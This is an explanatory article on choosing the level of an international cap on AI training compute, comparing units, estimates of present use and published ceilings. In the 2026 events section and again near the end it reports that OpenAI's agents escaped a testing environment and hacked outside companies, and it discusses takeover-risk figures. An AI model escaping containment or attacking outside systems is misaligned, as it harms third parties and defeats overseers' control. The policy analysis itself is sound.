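# Setting the level of an international cap on AI training compute

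## What a compute cap limits and what its level decides

An international compute cap is an agreement between states that limits the computation used to train the most advanced AI systems. "Compute" can mean computing power or the total computation that goes into a system. The ceiling is the number at which the states set their limit. No such agreement is in force, but several groups have published proposals, with ceilings that differ by a factor of about a thousand.

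The cap's level determines who has to give something up and how soon, and how much freedom each party keeps when its circumstances change after signing.

### Training compute and capability

Chatbots, coding agents and most other current AI systems run on neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, computers pass a very large amount of data through the network and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. One arithmetic step in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the total depends on the network's architecture and size, the volume and quality of the data, how many times the developer reuses the data,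 and the training algorithm.

A common rule of thumb for an ordinary language model is to estimate training compute, in FLOP, as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer chooses both quantities before training starts, so an inspector who sees the plans can estimate the total in advance with more confidence than anyone can predict the finished model's abilities.

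Those abilities roughly follow compute. General performance improves predictably as developers apply more of it, and the early studies that Sastry and colleagues cite found a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the model's prediction error by a roughly constant fraction. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient for frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues from the same scaling laws that capabilities grow exponentially with compute, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A power law in prediction error can't support that claim by itself, because lower error translates into useful skills much less regularly.

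Training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability for other reasons too. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same compute, so a fixed cap allows more capable models over time. Some specialised systems perform impressively with far less compute than frontier models use. A developer can also run many copies of a smaller model and pick the best answer, which sometimes matches the performance of a larger model.

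### Why limit compute

Negotiators would accept the proxy because the alternatives are harder to control. AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are public. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, so only one user can occupy a chip at a time, and whoever holds it can exclude others.

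Large collections of chips are also easy to spot. A supercomputer of 20,000 H100 chips, a type that Nvidia makes for data centres, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a power connection. The supply chain is also narrow. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only ASML produces. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies the future of AI, estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare, according to an interview summary titled *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

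Inspectors can find a data centre more easily than they can tell what it is computing. Satellite images don't show whether it is training an AI model, running a weather model or serving a chatbot to customers, so inspectors need records from the owner or devices on site, and both raise problems of privacy and commercial secrecy. A state might also put a data centre underground, though as of early 2024 nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. Training sites would also be harder to find if it became practical to spread training over many small ones.

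Another reason to act at the training stage is that a finished model is hard to control. It runs on relatively little hardware, and once someone steals its weights or the developer releases them, controlling every copy is nearly impossible. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on the use of AI as well, but argue that these alone would come too late for the most severe risks.

### What a ceiling can count

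"A limit on compute" can mean several things, including a limit on the total operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or on the speed of a machine, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Total operations equal speed multiplied by running time. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, so 20,000 of them running at 40% of peak would do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days and four times that in 360. A party's headroom is the gap between the ceiling and what the party uses when the ceiling is negotiated (its present use). The meaning of headroom depends on the unit in which the ceiling is set.

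**FLOP per training run** is the unit closest to the danger, because it measures the compute used to train a single model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this unit. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and the more dangerous kinds of research, and would verify compliance by tracking chips. Under a per-run cap, a party's headroom is the gap between the cap and its largest current run. The cap doesn't limit the number of runs or the size of a party's chip stock. Negotiators have to define a run, because a developer could otherwise train a model in stages and report each stage separately.

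**FLOP/s of a cluster.** A cluster is a set of chips connected closely enough to work as one machine. Sastry and colleagues discuss several enforcement mechanisms, including "compute caps" that physically limit the networking between chips. Headroom is the additional speed that a party could build into its largest cluster. An inspector can check this limit without reading any code, but a party can get round part of it by training for longer, as the arithmetic above shows.

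A cap can limit the number of chips installed in a country. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario and policy proposal that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes a limit of this kind. According to Buteau's summary in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments would limit how fast new compute comes into use and would auction permits for it. A country's headroom is the number of chips it may still install. The blog Continuations argues that even a coarse agreement between the United States and China would cause significant delay, because AI that improves itself depends on massive additions of capacity. The drawback is that chips serving hospitals and shops count against the cap just as much as chips that train frontier models.

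A cap on **the share of compute used for capability research** lets parties own as much compute as they like, but only a stated percentage of it may go towards making models more capable. A party's headroom is the permitted share minus the share it now uses, in percentage points.

### The AI Futures Project's proposals

The share of compute is the newest of these units, and the AI Futures Project has done the most to develop it. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively proposes rules for domestic US regulation, though the group thinks broadly similar rules would suit an international agreement.

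The simplest proposal is a temporary pause. The government would require companies to spend 100% of their compute on running existing models for outside customers, which leaves nothing for training. The next proposal would set minimum shares instead, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving about 5% for capability research. Companies would also have to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, since either practice would turn compute counted as customer use back into research.

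A regulator can hardly tell safety research from capability research, so the proposal requires companies to publish the code and results of all work done with the safety share of compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for the research and give the benefit to its competitors. Some of the work would still advance capabilities. In its own modelling, AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work does so as much as another 5% of compute would, which brings the effective research share closer to 10%.

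An alternative to minimum shares is to let companies automate their research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The group would ultimately prefer that outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates and that the government forbid anything above a threshold. The illustrative threshold is about 1% existential risk per month. It comes from an example in which racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover and regulation cuts this to 40%, spread over three companies. The group calls this threshold enormously high and compares it with aviation, where the American regulator allows one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

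Plan A acknowledges two problems that apply to any cap set as a share. A constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but the group would prefer to have that time later, when the danger is greater. An international deal would also build up a large stock of compute outside capability research, which could drive a very fast advance if the deal collapsed. Plan A's response is what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, under which each side could destroy the other's data centres.

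In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to measure the share of compute that goes to capability work. Each company logs every job its chips perform, converts the hours into a common unit, sorts the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In their worked example, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. They concede that this baseline method would not withstand serious attempts to cheat, but argue that further measures could hold the error to about 6%. Measuring the share is also harder than counting chips because, as they concede, "capability work" has no crisp definition.

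### Below, at or above present use

A cap can be set below, at or above present use, whatever unit it is measured in. Suppose that when talks begin, party A's largest training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and party B's takes 2 × 10²⁶. After signing, A has a shock, an unforeseen change in how much compute it needs, and now wants a run of 6.5 × 10²⁶. These figures are invented, and the table gives them in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

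| Ceiling per run | A's headroom at signing | B's headroom at signing | A after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −1 | 5.5 short |
| 5 | 0 | +3 | 1.5 short |
| 10 | +5 | +8 | 3.5 to spare |

With the ceiling at 1, both parties must stop doing something they already do, and A must give up far more than B, which is a lot to ask of the party that is ahead. It is also the only position that reduces the scale of training immediately, and for people who think today's runs are already close to disaster, that outweighs the sacrifice. Scher and colleagues take this view. They propose a limit below the runs behind current frontier models, in an agreement that would last until superintelligence could be developed safely, potentially for decades. Existing applications would remain available, since a ceiling on training does not restrict finished models.

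A ceiling of 5 holds A, the leader, at its current level, while B may catch up. A loses nothing on the day of signing, but once the shock comes it must forgo the run, reopen the negotiations or cheat.

With a cap of 10, both parties can continue everything they now do and give up only the right to exceed the cap. A can also absorb the shock without breaking the agreement. Such a cap is easier to agree to and keep, and it may restrain nobody for a while. Its safety depends on the danger level, which the table leaves out. This is the amount of training compute at which a model is expected to become unacceptably dangerous, given the algorithms available at the time. If the danger level were 8, the agreement would permit the run it was meant to prevent. A cap above present use is safe only if the danger level is higher than the cap.

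The table also shows that the same ceiling can affect two parties differently. A ceiling of 5 leaves A no room and B a good deal. If the ceiling is set as a share of compute, its effect on a single party can also change over time. A company that cuts its research share from 66% to 20%, as in the example from Dean and Larsen, immediately falls well below its present use. But if its total compute then grows 3.3 times, 20% of the new total equals 66% of the old one, and the company does as much capability research as before. A ceiling on the share therefore slows a growing party but does not stop it, unless a second ceiling limits its total compute.

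### The state of play

Governments are not yet arguing over what level to set. During 2026 the debate was about whether to slow AI development at all, and the preferred word for slowing down was "pacing".

In early July the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the United States and China would declare their compute, pause new training runs and, after long negotiations, resume under a regime in which companies publish their research. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains at length how compute becomes visible and how each side could destroy the other's, but contains no decision procedures. The objection is fair, and it applies fairly strongly to the level of a cap, which somebody has to choose and later revise.

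On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out a week later. More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had signed it by the time of Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The letter, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that deliberate pacing would need. It does not ask for a slowdown, and it notes that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, since each side would prefer that everyone slow down but fears being the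 only one to do so.

"Pacing" has been used to mean many things. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls the term vague and proposes defining it as thresholds set in advance. If automated AI research crossed one, resources would move from the riskiest work to safety or to wider use of existing models. This limit would leave room above the present pace, so AI could still improve much faster than it does today, but it would be measured in research activities rather than FLOP.

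The dispute became public on 12 September, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build its successors could outrun human control. He proposes first placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with government support, to limit the rate of progress, followed by coordination with authoritarian states as far as verification allows. He says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement.

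President Trump rejected it within days, called the concerns a hoax and said that whoever wins AI wins. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already dismissed the risks as overblown, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, saw an attempt by established companies to hold back newer rivals. Vice President JD Vance said the companies' appeals for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). The essay also urged tighter American controls on chip exports to China, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as a Cold War manual, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, noted that Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable.

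Later that month Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year. AI Futures Project estimates the lead in raw capability at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, since much of China's progress draws on American models and algorithms. If that is right, the United States could slow down alone for perhaps a year, and a longer slowdown would need an agreement.

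The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. It also cited a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's account promised greater cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

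CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Such controls restrict a rival's compute without limiting that of the country imposing them. No international compute cap is in force, and neither leader announced one at the meeting.

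## Measuring present use and estimating the danger level

Anyone choosing a ceiling needs to know how much compute the largest training runs use today, and how much would be enough to produce an unacceptably dangerous model. Outsiders can estimate present use, though even a good estimate may be wrong by a factor of three. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the danger level, and much of the thousandfold spread between published ceilings comes from different ways of dealing with that uncertainty.

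### The largest training runs

Most public figures on training compute come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose database covers more than 3,200 AI models. An undated Epoch AI overview lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This figure is probably out of date, because the overview also lists the largest known data centre as equivalent to about 700,000 H100 chips, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, lists a larger one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, equivalent to 1.5 million.

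Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: four to six), doubling every 5.2 months. Seventeen months of growth at that rate from the known record, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, would bring the largest run to about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a tenfold increase. This is likely too high, because Grok 4 was unusually large for its date and the trend describes the leading group of models rather than the record holder. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the training compute of the largest model of 2026, "probably Mythos 5" from Anthropic, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

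Colossus 2 could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40% of its peak speed, so the hardware would allow any of these figures. Present use is therefore between 5 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The forum's estimate is a reasonable middle value, though it is one writer's inference.

Growth in training compute may slow. Developers have lengthened their runs by about 1.4 times a year, which accounts for roughly a third of the scaling since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months to be a poor use of money, a limit frontier developers would reach around 2027. They could use more chips at once, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising only about 2.5 times a year. The LessWrong post forecasts a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, which implies just under fourfold growth a year.

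The growth rate of training compute matters as much to negotiators as its present level. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year, a cap set at twice that run would be reached in about five months. A cap set at ten times the largest run would be reached in about 17 months, and the negotiations alone might take that long. An agreement would therefore have to specify the date on which present use is measured.

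An alternative is to define the threshold relative to the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2028, with a median of 81, while the number released within a factor of ten of the largest run stays at around 14 to 16. A threshold that moves with the frontier keeps the number of regulated models manageable, so it suits a reporting rule, but it can't serve as a cap because every record run would raise it.

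### How outsiders estimate a run

The simplest case is a developer who reports how many chips it used and for how long. Epoch AI's *Estimation* works through ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 whose developer reported about 2,500 V100-days of training, a V100-day being one V100 chip running for a day. A V100 performs up to 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Chips in real training runs fall well short of their peak because they wait for memory and for each other, and Epoch AI assumes that these reached 30% of it. The total is then

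2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of their chips' peak throughput, so a wrong guess about this fraction changes the compute estimate by less than a factor of two. Errors in the number of chips or the length of the run can change it far more.

When Epoch AI knows the model's design, it prefers to count the operations. Passing a token forward through the network takes about two operations per weight, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about four. The total of six is the factor in the rule of thumb for training compute. If a model activates only a fraction of its weights for each token, the count includes only the active weights.

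If a developer discloses neither its hardware nor its design, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute it knows, then finds the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. The method assumes a relationship between compute and ability, which is what someone looking for the danger level is trying to find. Epoch AI therefore tells researchers to exclude these estimates when they study that relationship.

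Epoch AI grades its estimates by their 90% confidence intervals. A "confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 either way, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of how long OpenAI trained the model and on what. If the Grok 4 estimate deserved the best grade, its 90% interval would run from 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷. Outside estimates would then be too imprecise to establish whether Grok 4 exceeded a cap of 10²⁷, let alone whether its successors did.

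States have to set the cap before inspections begin, when each will probably have only outside estimates of its rivals' training runs. An agreement could later replace these estimates with declared figures that inspectors check.

A company's total compute use is easier to estimate than the compute used in a single training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Google DeepMind 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million). For all five companies covered, the upper end of the interval is at most 2.7 times the lower end, compared with nine times for a "confident" estimate of a single run. The estimates draw on financial filings and on electrical power, which OpenAI has disclosed, and both are harder to keep secret than the details of a training run. Present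 use would therefore be easier to establish if the cap counted chips.

### What to include in the count

Inspectors with full access to a developer's logs would still need rules about what to count. The most basic problem is arithmetic precision. Chips can work with shorter or longer numbers and run faster with shorter ones. An H100 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay that proposes worldwide compute limits, would count in 16-bit operations and convert the rest. The choice of counting rule could put a party over or under the cap without any change in what it does.

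Post-training is a bigger problem. Developers first train a model to predict text (pre-training), then train it further to follow instructions, use tools or reason through a problem before it answers. Epoch AI's compute figure for a model includes the training of any pre-trained model the developer built on, but Epoch records the compute for later training, which it calls fine-tuning, in a separate column. If a treaty doesn't add the two together, developers can get around the cap by training in stages. If it does, the parties must agree how to treat a model that one company trains in 2026 and several others keep training for years.

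Synthetic data raises the same problem in a form that is harder to trace. In what developers call distillation, a large model writes training data for a small one, which picks up much of the larger model's ability. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model and 5 × 10²⁵ to train a small one on its outputs. Counting only the small model's own training gives 5 × 10²⁵. Aguirre's method gives 8.5 × 10²⁶, because it includes every computation whose result could have changed the final output, including the computation behind any AI-generated data. Under a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, the small model would be legal by the first count but far over the limit by the second.

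Under Aguirre's rule, the chain ends wherever a human has significantly changed the data. The rule also excludes trial models that a person has judged and discarded. Both exceptions are sensible, since otherwise the count would never end, but they encourage developers to reset the count to zero by having someone lightly edit the synthetic data. Developers also collect AI-written text from the web, and nobody can trace the compute behind it.

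Excluding trials leaves out a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other companies. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies test many training recipes at small scale before they commit to an expensive run. A ceiling on FLOP per run doesn't restrict these experiments as long as each is small, so much of the work that makes later runs more efficient can continue.

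### The published ceilings

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for enforcing or verifying international AI agreements, four of which include a number for the ceiling. Two of these are the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Aguirre's essay. The third, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), describes a "pause button" for large training runs, based on controls over chips. The fourth, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), is a plan to keep the world safe from extinction by AI for at least 20 years.

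The comparison in the fourth column below uses Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as present use. The last column gives the time Colossus 2 would need to reach the ceiling at 40% of its peak speed.

| Proposal | Ceiling per training run | Oversight begins at | Against present use | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP | Below, by a factor of 500 | 28 minutes |
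| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | Below, by a factor of 50 | 4.6 hours |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP, with a speed limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Above, by a factor of 2 | 19 days |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP, with a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Above, by a factor of 2 | 19 days |

If the largest run has already reached 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as the LessWrong post estimates, both ceilings of 10²⁷ are slightly below present use. Aguirre chose this number because it exceeded the compute used for any system at the time, when the largest models had used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The gap between the largest run and the ceiling has since shrunk to a factor of two or disappeared, and no party has agreed to any cap.

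The ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP is less firm than it looks in the table. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as an example of an initial ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny when a run crosses it, but Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists it as a strict limit in the later one. Existing laws use similar thresholds to impose extra duties rather than forbid training runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶.

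The speed limits can restrict training more than the compute ceilings proposed with them. A cluster limited to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s, would take more than three years to perform 10²⁷ operations even at its full theoretical speed. If the limit in *A Narrow Path* covers the clusters used for training, and a run lasts nine months at 40% of peak, the largest possible run would be just under 10²⁶ FLOP, about a tenth of the stated ceiling and below any estimate of present use.

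Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies to finished models as they produce answers. It matches a rough estimate elsewhere in the essay of the speed OpenAI's o3 would need to solve puzzles from ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, as fast as a competent person. The model spent perhaps 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle, and a person takes 10 to 100 seconds. The limit might therefore hold a system of o3's efficiency to roughly human pace on such problems, but a more efficient model would solve them faster under the same limit.

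Aguirre treats the compute limits as a backstop. He describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and expects a hard cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that, unless the cap is quite low, it probably won't prevent general AI powerful enough to disrupt society. To address that danger, he relies on licensing and on strict legal liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. A ceiling of 10²⁷ is easier to defend alongside these measures than alone. Scher and colleagues rely much more on the ceiling, backed by restrictions on research, so they need to be more confident that it lies below the danger level.

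### Why scaling laws do not give the danger level

The obvious way to estimate the danger level would be to extrapolate from scaling laws, which developers routinely fit to small models to predict how a large one will turn out. The version Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 relates pre-training compute to prediction error, measured as cross-entropy loss on text the model has not seen.

Loss measures how surprised the model is by the next token. If it gave the correct token a probability of 1 in 8, the loss on that token is ln 8, or about 2.1, and the model's overall loss is the average over a large sample of text. In its simplest form the law is

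L(C) = a × C^(−b),

where C is training compute and a and b are constants fitted to the small runs. Take b = 0.05 as an illustration. Moving from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, the whole distance between the lowest and highest published ceilings, then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71. A developer can predict this 29% reduction quite accurately before it trains the larger model. But a state needs to know whether the model could design a pathogen or take over AI research, and the 29% has no known translation into either.

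MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* discusses attempts to translate training compute into capability. One, by Barnett and Besiroglu, is based on how much of a model's writing a judge would need to read to tell it from a human's. The lower the model's loss, the more the judge would need to read, and a model that passed as an expert for long enough could presumably do the expert's work. Another approach relates compute directly to benchmark scores, without using loss. Pimpale and colleagues found a close correlation between the two, but it helps only if the benchmark resembles the dangerous activity, and matching benchmarks to real work is notoriously difficult. Evaluators also can't safely collect data at the high-compute end of the curve, because each data point would require a dangerous model.

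The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed while compute grows, but in practice all three change together. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Transformer reports that some people suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. A curve fitted to one company's models would have given wrong predictions for another's.

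Pre-training is also no longer the only stage at which more compute makes a model more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, while the company's later reasoning models, o1 and o3, scored 78% and 88%. Human experts score about 70%. Aguirre credits the jump largely to methods that let a model work through a problem at length before it answers. These methods need extra compute after pre-training and again when the model is used, and a law that relates pre-training compute to loss doesn't account for that extra compute.

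MIRI allows that scaling laws might support solid predictions during a halt, if the halt had stopped progress in algorithms and data. These predictions would come too late for the first ceiling, because the parties would have to choose a number, sign the agreement, stop the research and then wait for the danger level to become easier to estimate. That is a good reason to treat any initial figure as provisional.

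States could test models for dangerous abilities instead of setting a limit in FLOP. MIRI objects that a test needs a finished model, and a sufficiently dangerous one may be impossible to contain by then. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for particular dangers miss failures nobody has thought of. They would still use a broad set of capability tests to adjust a compute threshold over time, with a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

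### MIRI's case for a ceiling far below the frontier

MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing catastrophic risk, an aim that most advocates of a higher ceiling could accept. Setting the ceiling too low wastes a great deal of value, while setting it too high could be disastrous. Because nobody knows how much compute is enough for superintelligence, or for a system that automates AI research, MIRI would rather err on the low side. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

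The comparison depends on how close models might be to the danger level. MIRI believes that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but it saw signs that they were getting close. Companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would substantially help novices trying to make biological or chemical weapons. There was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up research inside the companies, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI also worries that if models capable of automated research were widely available, inspectors would find the agreement's restrictions on research much harder to verify.

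Delay is a further reason to set a lower cap. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after the proposal. By then, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a more capable model, because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three or more each year.

These arguments support a ceiling below the frontier but not 10²⁴ FLOP specifically, and MIRI says it is not tied to that figure. A training run of that size costs around a million dollars. The ceiling is also below the training compute of two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). MIRI acknowledges that the choice is a gamble. Parties could train up to 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, using only algorithms that existed before the agreement, so MIRI is betting that those algorithms can't produce superintelligence with that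 much compute. Training below 10²² FLOP would not be monitored, so MIRI is also betting that even new algorithms, developed in breach of the research restrictions, couldn't produce superintelligence at that scale.

A higher cap would be easier to monitor. MIRI acknowledges that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ on 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, and that detection gets much harder below that size. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A secret site just too small for satellites to find reliably could therefore use about 30 times the compute allowed by MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would need to find it by other means, such as chip records or informants.

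MIRI gives this consideration little weight and relies instead on a rule that nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, an unprecedentedly long run that somebody might notice. They would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week. The 730-day figure corresponds to 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed; with 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak, the run would take about five years. MIRI admits that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably. This is a serious weakness because the lower the ceiling, the more the agreement depends on finding small clusters.

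MIRI addresses the lost benefits mainly by pointing out that existing models would remain available, including those trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and that developers could post-train them with up to 10²³ FLOP. The parties could make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The monitoring threshold is high enough that hobbyists and ordinary computer users wouldn't cross it by accident. The world would give up the next generation of general models. The size of that loss depends on what those models would have done, and MIRI does not estimate it.

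The aim of a cap also affects where it should be set. Someone worried mainly about jobs might want to prevent any improvement on existing models, because even small gains could put people out of work. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and expects, or at least hopes, that the danger level is above the best existing models. It recommends staying below those models only because it doesn't know how far above them the danger level is.

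### The argument from runs already completed

A critic of the agreement has argued that its limits could be looser. The largest known training runs used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and caused no catastrophe, so the critic reasons that runs with less effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) should be tolerable. The critic applied this argument to the limit on unmonitored chips. At half of peak speed, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms improve tenfold, 64 chips would need about 50 years to match that run, which the critic considers safe enough if the aim is to keep a secret project about that far from matching a frontier model.

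The authors replied that they and the critic disagree about chips mostly because they disagree about the ceiling. They are trying to stop a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP, while the critic is trying to stop one 500 times larger. They pointed to their reasons for the lower figure and noted that 8-bit arithmetic would double the speed of each chip.

The dispute is then about the ceiling again, and the critic has a point about it. A completed run puts a lower bound on the danger level, which scaling laws can't do. If a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP produced a model that was not unacceptably dangerous, the danger level for that developer's methods at that time was above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI's own view of the frontier models implies the same.

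However, the bound weakens with time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year and the agreement takes two years to enter into force, the same run shows only that about 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP will be tolerable by then. The critic's tenfold allowance for better algorithms gives a similar figure, 5 × 10²⁵. Both are some fifty times MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴. At a threefold fall each year, the bound would take between five and six years to reach that ceiling, so the ceiling includes a wide margin beyond the delay MIRI describes.

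Part of the margin is justified because "completed safely" judges a model at one moment. People keep finding new ways to use a model after its release, and further post-training can give it abilities it lacked when it passed its tests. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, after the critic wrote, was not a catastrophe, but it makes it harder to treat the absence of one as proof of safety. The size of the margin needed to allow for these doubts is a matter of judgement, and a state that fully accepted the critic's argument could reasonably propose 5 × 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁴.

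The same argument does not support a ceiling above present use. Completed runs are evidence only about the compute they used, and any delay before the agreement takes effect lowers the figure they support. A more recent and larger run raises the lower bound on the danger level, but it raises present use by the same amount. Anyone who wants a ceiling above present use needs a separate reason to believe that the danger level is higher still, or has to accept the risk that it is not.

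## When room above present use makes an agreement better

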